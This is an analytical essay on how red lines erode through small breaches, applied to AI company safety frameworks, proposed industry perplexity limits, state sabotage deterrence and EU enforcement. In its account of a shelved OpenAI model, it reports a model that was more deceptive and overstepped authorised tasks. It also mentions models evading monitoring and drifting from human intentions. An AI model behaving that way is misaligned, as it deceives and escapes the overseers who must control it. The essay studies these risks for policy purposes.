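A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but requires a heavier punishment, as an invented example shows. Suppose each unit of a breach is worth 1 to the challenger, and the defender's measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the defender responds to any reading more than 1 unit over the limit, it responds to false alarms in 16 per cent of rounds, and a punishment of about 4.1 makes even the smallest slice unprofitable. If it waits for a reading 3 units over, false alarms fall to about one round in 740, but the punishment must be about 226. The average loss from mistaken punishments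 still falls, from 0.66 to 0.3 a round. In Wolitzky's model, the heavy punishment is the loss of a long peaceful future, which is why both sides have to be patient.

If only the defender sees the signal, it can safely ignore every bad reading. The challenger therefore claims more and more, until it is claiming the whole stake and the defender loses nothing by fighting. This result covers strategies based only on events both sides can see, plus the defender's latest signal. More complicated strategies might do better, but Wolitzky doubts that they would be realistic. He advises defenders to commit to publicising breaches. Firms and governments often conceal hacks, which spares them a difficult decision about how to respond but makes hackers harder to deter.

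In the model, if one rejection starts a permanent conflict, the chance of having avoided conflict falls towards zero over time, whether or not the challenger sees the signals. The risk of rejection has to persist, because if it became negligible, the challenger would take as much as it could. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of a century without conflict is about 37 per cent, and the chance of five centuries without one is below 1 per cent. The theorem doesn't specify when conflict will start, so a line could still hold for as long as anyone needs it. But the result is still a good reason to prefer responses that can end, such as sanctions with stated conditions for lifting them.

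### Precise lines, vague lines and tripwires

With a precise line, the challenger knows how much it can safely take. According to RAND, an American research organisation, the governments of Russia, China and Iran have all taken advantage of this. They act below the thresholds at which the United States would enter a major conflict, and try to push those thresholds higher. Land grabs have changed in a similar way. According to a summary of Altman's research in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, states used to start wars and then occupy large territories, but since 1945 they have seized small areas and tried to avoid war.

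Challengers can also satisfy a precise rule on a technicality. During the Korean War, the tacit rules required Chinese bombing raids to start from North Korea. Aircraft from Manchuria complied by touching their wheels down on a North Korean airstrip on the way to their targets.

A vague line invites probes. Worse, it leaves the defender to decide what the line means when a strict reading is most dangerous. The Western powers had a clear commitment to West Berlin but an ambiguous one to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, this ambiguity allowed them to decide that their obligation did not require force. *The Art of Commitment* suggests that the Soviets probably expected this.

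West Berlin itself was much harder to take piece by piece. It contained about 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they served as a tripwire, which makes the response to a crossing automatic or nearly so. An attack would have killed them, and their governments would have had to respond. The area was also too small for the Allies to ignore minor encroachments. Everyone knew where the line was, but nobody knew exactly what would follow a crossing or where it would stop. This is probably better than a vague line with a precise penalty, because the challenger cannot excuse a crossing as a misunderstanding or work out the consequences in advance.

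But a tripwire protects only what it surrounds. The garrison did not prevent the Berlin Wall, and there was some jockeying over Steinstücken, a small Western enclave outside the city limits. Showing more resolve would not necessarily have closed such gaps. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, contrasts the established view that states prevail in crises by signalling resolve with Altman's *Advancing Without Attacking* (2018), which focuses on how states manoeuvre around the use of force.

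A defender deciding where to draw a line often has to choose which gap to leave. Altman and Miller note that a state trying to stop another from getting nuclear weapons could forbid it to enrich uranium, build a weapon or conduct a test, and they ask how a proliferator could exploit each rule. A test is easy to see, but a state that tests a weapon already has one. Enrichment comes earlier, but it is a matter of degree and has civilian uses. Building the weapon is closest to what the defender fears, but it can happen in a secret workshop. None of these acts is early, distinct and visible, so a defender may need more than one line, with milder responses for crossing the earlier ones.

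A precise line is still usually better than a vague one. The defender can calculate what it stands to lose short of the line, and the challenger's next step after that has to be conspicuous. Precision helps only if the defender can tolerate losing everything up to the line and will respond when the challenger reaches it. Gould-Davies, who thinks "red line" is a bad metaphor, objects that what states say they won't accept can change radically and quickly. One of his examples is President Obama, who called Syrian use of chemical weapons a red line in 2012 but did not use force after a large chemical attack the next year.

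### Punishing small breaches at random

When a line cannot be made precise, *The Art of Commitment* suggests setting an occasional booby trap at random, which might deter about as well as a reliable tripwire in the long run.

In the earlier example, a punishment of just over 9.8 was enough to deter a challenger who hoped for later gains of 19 and was certain of a response. If the challenger expects a response to only one breach in ten, the punishment must exceed 188. Even for a challenger who wants only the one slice, the punishment needed rises from 0.3 to 7.5. A defender who responds less often therefore has to make each response far out of proportion to the breach.

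Punishing only one breach in ten is hard to defend as fair. The punished party can point to nine others who did the same thing and went unpunished, and allies or the public may well take its side. Its breach may even have been an honest mistake. The punishment is also more likely to lead to escalation, because a challenger who believed its breach was below the threshold will see a heavy response as an unprovoked attack. The nine unpunished breaches also become precedents.

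Random inspections avoid most of these problems when breaches are hard to see. Everyone faces the same chance of inspection, and the defender treats every breach it finds alike. The lottery in Wolitzky's model has a similar effect when signals are visible. Both sides know the rule and see the draw, so a lenient outcome does not look like weakness. Governments are unlikely to settle military crises by lottery, though. Unpredictable punishment makes most sense where a moderate penalty would deter and retaliation would do little damage, which is more common in a school or a tax office than on a disputed border.

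### A checklist for judging a line

- Would both sides pick out the same place without a long explanation?
- If the challenger crosses by the smallest possible amount, is there another stopping place that would be just as easy to defend? If so, the challenger will probably propose it.
- How much can the challenger take without crossing, and can the defender afford to lose all of it?
- How soon will the defender detect a crossing, and can it show the challenger the evidence?
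- Who decides whether to respond? Could the same small steps change their values, or replace them with people who care less?
- What does the defender lose if it lets a clear crossing pass?
- Would the response be tolerable if the alarm turned out to be false, and can the defender stop it once it has begun?

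## Applying this to red lines for AI

Many red lines for AI concern abilities that grow a little with every new model. A company can therefore pass a dangerous level of capability without planning to, and without any single release standing out. Whether a line holds depends on who could cross it in small steps, who would notice, and what a responder would lose by acting. These factors differ among companies' promises about their own models, shared limits on a numerical scale, and rules that governments enforce. Companies and their critics mostly discuss these lines in terms of evidence and competition, so treating small crossings as salami tactics is an interpretation.

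### Lines that companies set for themselves

A safety framework is an AI company's published statement of which model capabilities or risks require which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low.

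Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". Its new safety roadmap contains public goals instead of hard commitments. Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. The company also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

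Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: governments had moved slowly, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but the case for acting was weak when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

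OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. It had previously promised not to release models that posed more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

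The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's clearer structure and new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how reliable the safeguards must be. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A danger outside the list could therefore keep growing without crossing any line.

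The provision about rivals is especially open to salami tactics. If several companies adopt such a provision, the first to release a dangerous model lowers the threshold for all of them. Some of Anthropic's promises work in the opposite direction, committing it to stricter measures if it can be confident that its competitors are following them too.

Manipulation returned in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. The framework includes harmful manipulation among its four categories of risk, probably because the EU's code of practice names that risk.

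In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it abandoned that line all at once by removing the pledge from its AI principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The pledge was so clear that even a small exception would have been conspicuous, but Google was willing to drop the whole pledge openly.

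Companies have also kept to limits at some disadvantage to themselves. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

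A delay of weeks or months is expensive for a company, but it is worthwhile if the danger is serious. Detection is the weaker point. OpenAI both tested GPT-6.1 Astra and decided what to do about the results. If the model had failed by a little and OpenAI had released it anyway, outsiders might never have known. In Wolitzky's model, a defender can always overlook evidence that no one else sees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors and would also report incidents.

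### Telling erosion from learning

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, worry that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. Anthropic responds to the charge of eroding its commitments by saying it always meant the policy to change as models and evidence changed.

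Version 3.0 is a poor example of salami tactics, because it was a large change that Anthropic announced and explained. The longer series of revisions is closer to Gandhi's problem with the pills, because the people who decide on each change have already got used to the last one, and competition gives them a reason to keep revising.

The reason for a revision is one clue. A company might revise a red line because new experiments show that a capability is less dangerous than it feared, or because a safeguard is too expensive when its rivals do without. The second reason can still justify a change, but the danger is as great as before. Anthropic's reasons include both uncertainty about the danger and the difficulty of acting alone.

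Timing also matters. Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher capability levels. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI updated its framework right before releasing its o3 model. A company preparing a release has an honest reason to finish its rules, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI relaxed them to suit the model. It would be more worrying if a company repeatedly relaxed a rule just as a model was about to break it.

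Outsiders should also compare each version with the first, not just the previous one, because each change might look minor on its own. Anthropic published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* makes it easier to compare one part of the policy with the original, because it preserves the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed.

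The same principle applies to the thresholds themselves. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress, probably because of automation, reaches double its rate before AI contributed significantly to the research. If progress speeds up by 20 per cent every year, it never doubles from one year to the next, but by the fourth year it is more than double the starting rate. Because Anthropic's baseline is fixed, this gradual acceleration still counts towards the threshold.

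That protection lasts only as long as the definition stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to this threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company also decides for itself whether a model has met them. A company could make its revisions easier to judge by announcing beforehand which findings would lead it to loosen a rule and which to tighten one.

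### Limits on a continuous scale

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all the leading AI companies would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI published a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its latest models score below 0.8. These must be losses, since perplexity can't go below 1.

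A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for a breach. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called their post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

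Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but identifies three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, to improve it much further. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

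| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the losses of the first three models differed by at most about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the total fall in loss since GPT-3.5. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Schelling's child similarly stood up without going any deeper into the water.

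Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same ratio held under a limit, two years of progress would take nearly four. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies, especially once a limit gave them a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

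Kaplan's other two objections appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. First, a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Second, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

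Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might find it harder to judge whether a new way of splitting text into units was also a trick. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company that then broke the limit could catch up very quickly. The first visible breach might therefore be large, and the temptation to commit it would grow for as long as the limit lasted. They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and others could improve it later.

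The loss scale has no obvious focal point. A company at 0.79 can correctly argue that 0.78 is hardly different. A round number such as 0.75 would be easy to remember, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so 0.75 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

Today's frontier is a better place to draw the line. Larsen and colleagues consider a simple rule under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity than today's frontier models for at least the next few months. "No further" stands out for the same reason as "no nuclear weapons". But Altman and Brockman want limits that evolve, and after the first planned increase the companies would need a new place to stop. The condition for raising the limit may therefore matter more than the number. Pachocki would make each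 increase depend on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Such a milestone could be a focal point if the companies chose a test for it in advance and outsiders ran the test.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things together: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are still matters of degree. A related proposal by Amodei comes closer to a clear line. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The number of days is arbitrary, but any such use during that period would be a breach, which auditors inside the company could look for in the records.

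### Lines that states enforce

Governments can impose penalties that a company would never impose on itself. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and prominent AI researchers, urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Some of the limits it suggests would be easier than others to erode through small transgressions. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is fairly clear, although an AI system that only advised commanders could still gain influence gradually. A ban on AI systems that significantly improve themselves without human authorisation would depend on the meaning of "significantly", much as the parent's rule depended on the meaning of "in".

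Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more forceful kind of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that expecting this should deter every state from trying. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

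The danger that most concerns them is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Critics object that gradual progress towards it leaves no clear moment to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need a clearer and earlier trigger. Anthropic's experience supports the objection. If a company with full access to its own models can't always tell whether they have crossed a threshold, a foreign intelligence service will find it harder still. Bombing a laboratory's data centre could also start a war, which is a large risk to take over a small increase in the share of research the laboratory hands to AI.

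Milder sabotage makes a response to a small step more plausible. But covert sabotage is a weak deterrent if the damage to a training run looks like an ordinary technical failure, because the developer doesn't learn that it has crossed a line and will probably repair the damage and carry on. If the attacker reveals its role, it sends a clear message but also invites retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the stages of escalation clear to one another beforehand. This would help only if they also agreed on what would set off each stage.

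Laws can make it much easier to respond to a small breach. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has since August 2026 been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a small fine for a small breach and save market restrictions for a serious one. A company might still decide that a breach is worth the fine. If its turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. With only an even chance of paying that, its expected fine would be €300 million, so a breach worth €400 million would still be profitable unless the company also feared losing access to the market.

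In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. It set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule protects companies from arbitrary interference. But if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the government may never be able to show that any one of them makes catastrophe imminent. If it eventually can, blocking that model may be too late. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate provision that would have overridden some state laws.

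European law also imposes duties that are easier to enforce than a limit on danger. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Experts can disagree for months about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a missing evaluation or an unreported incident is usually a plain breach. A regulator can punish it without proving that the model is dangerous. A company could still meet all these duties while its models became steadily more dangerous, so the regulator also needs the power to act on the evaluation results.
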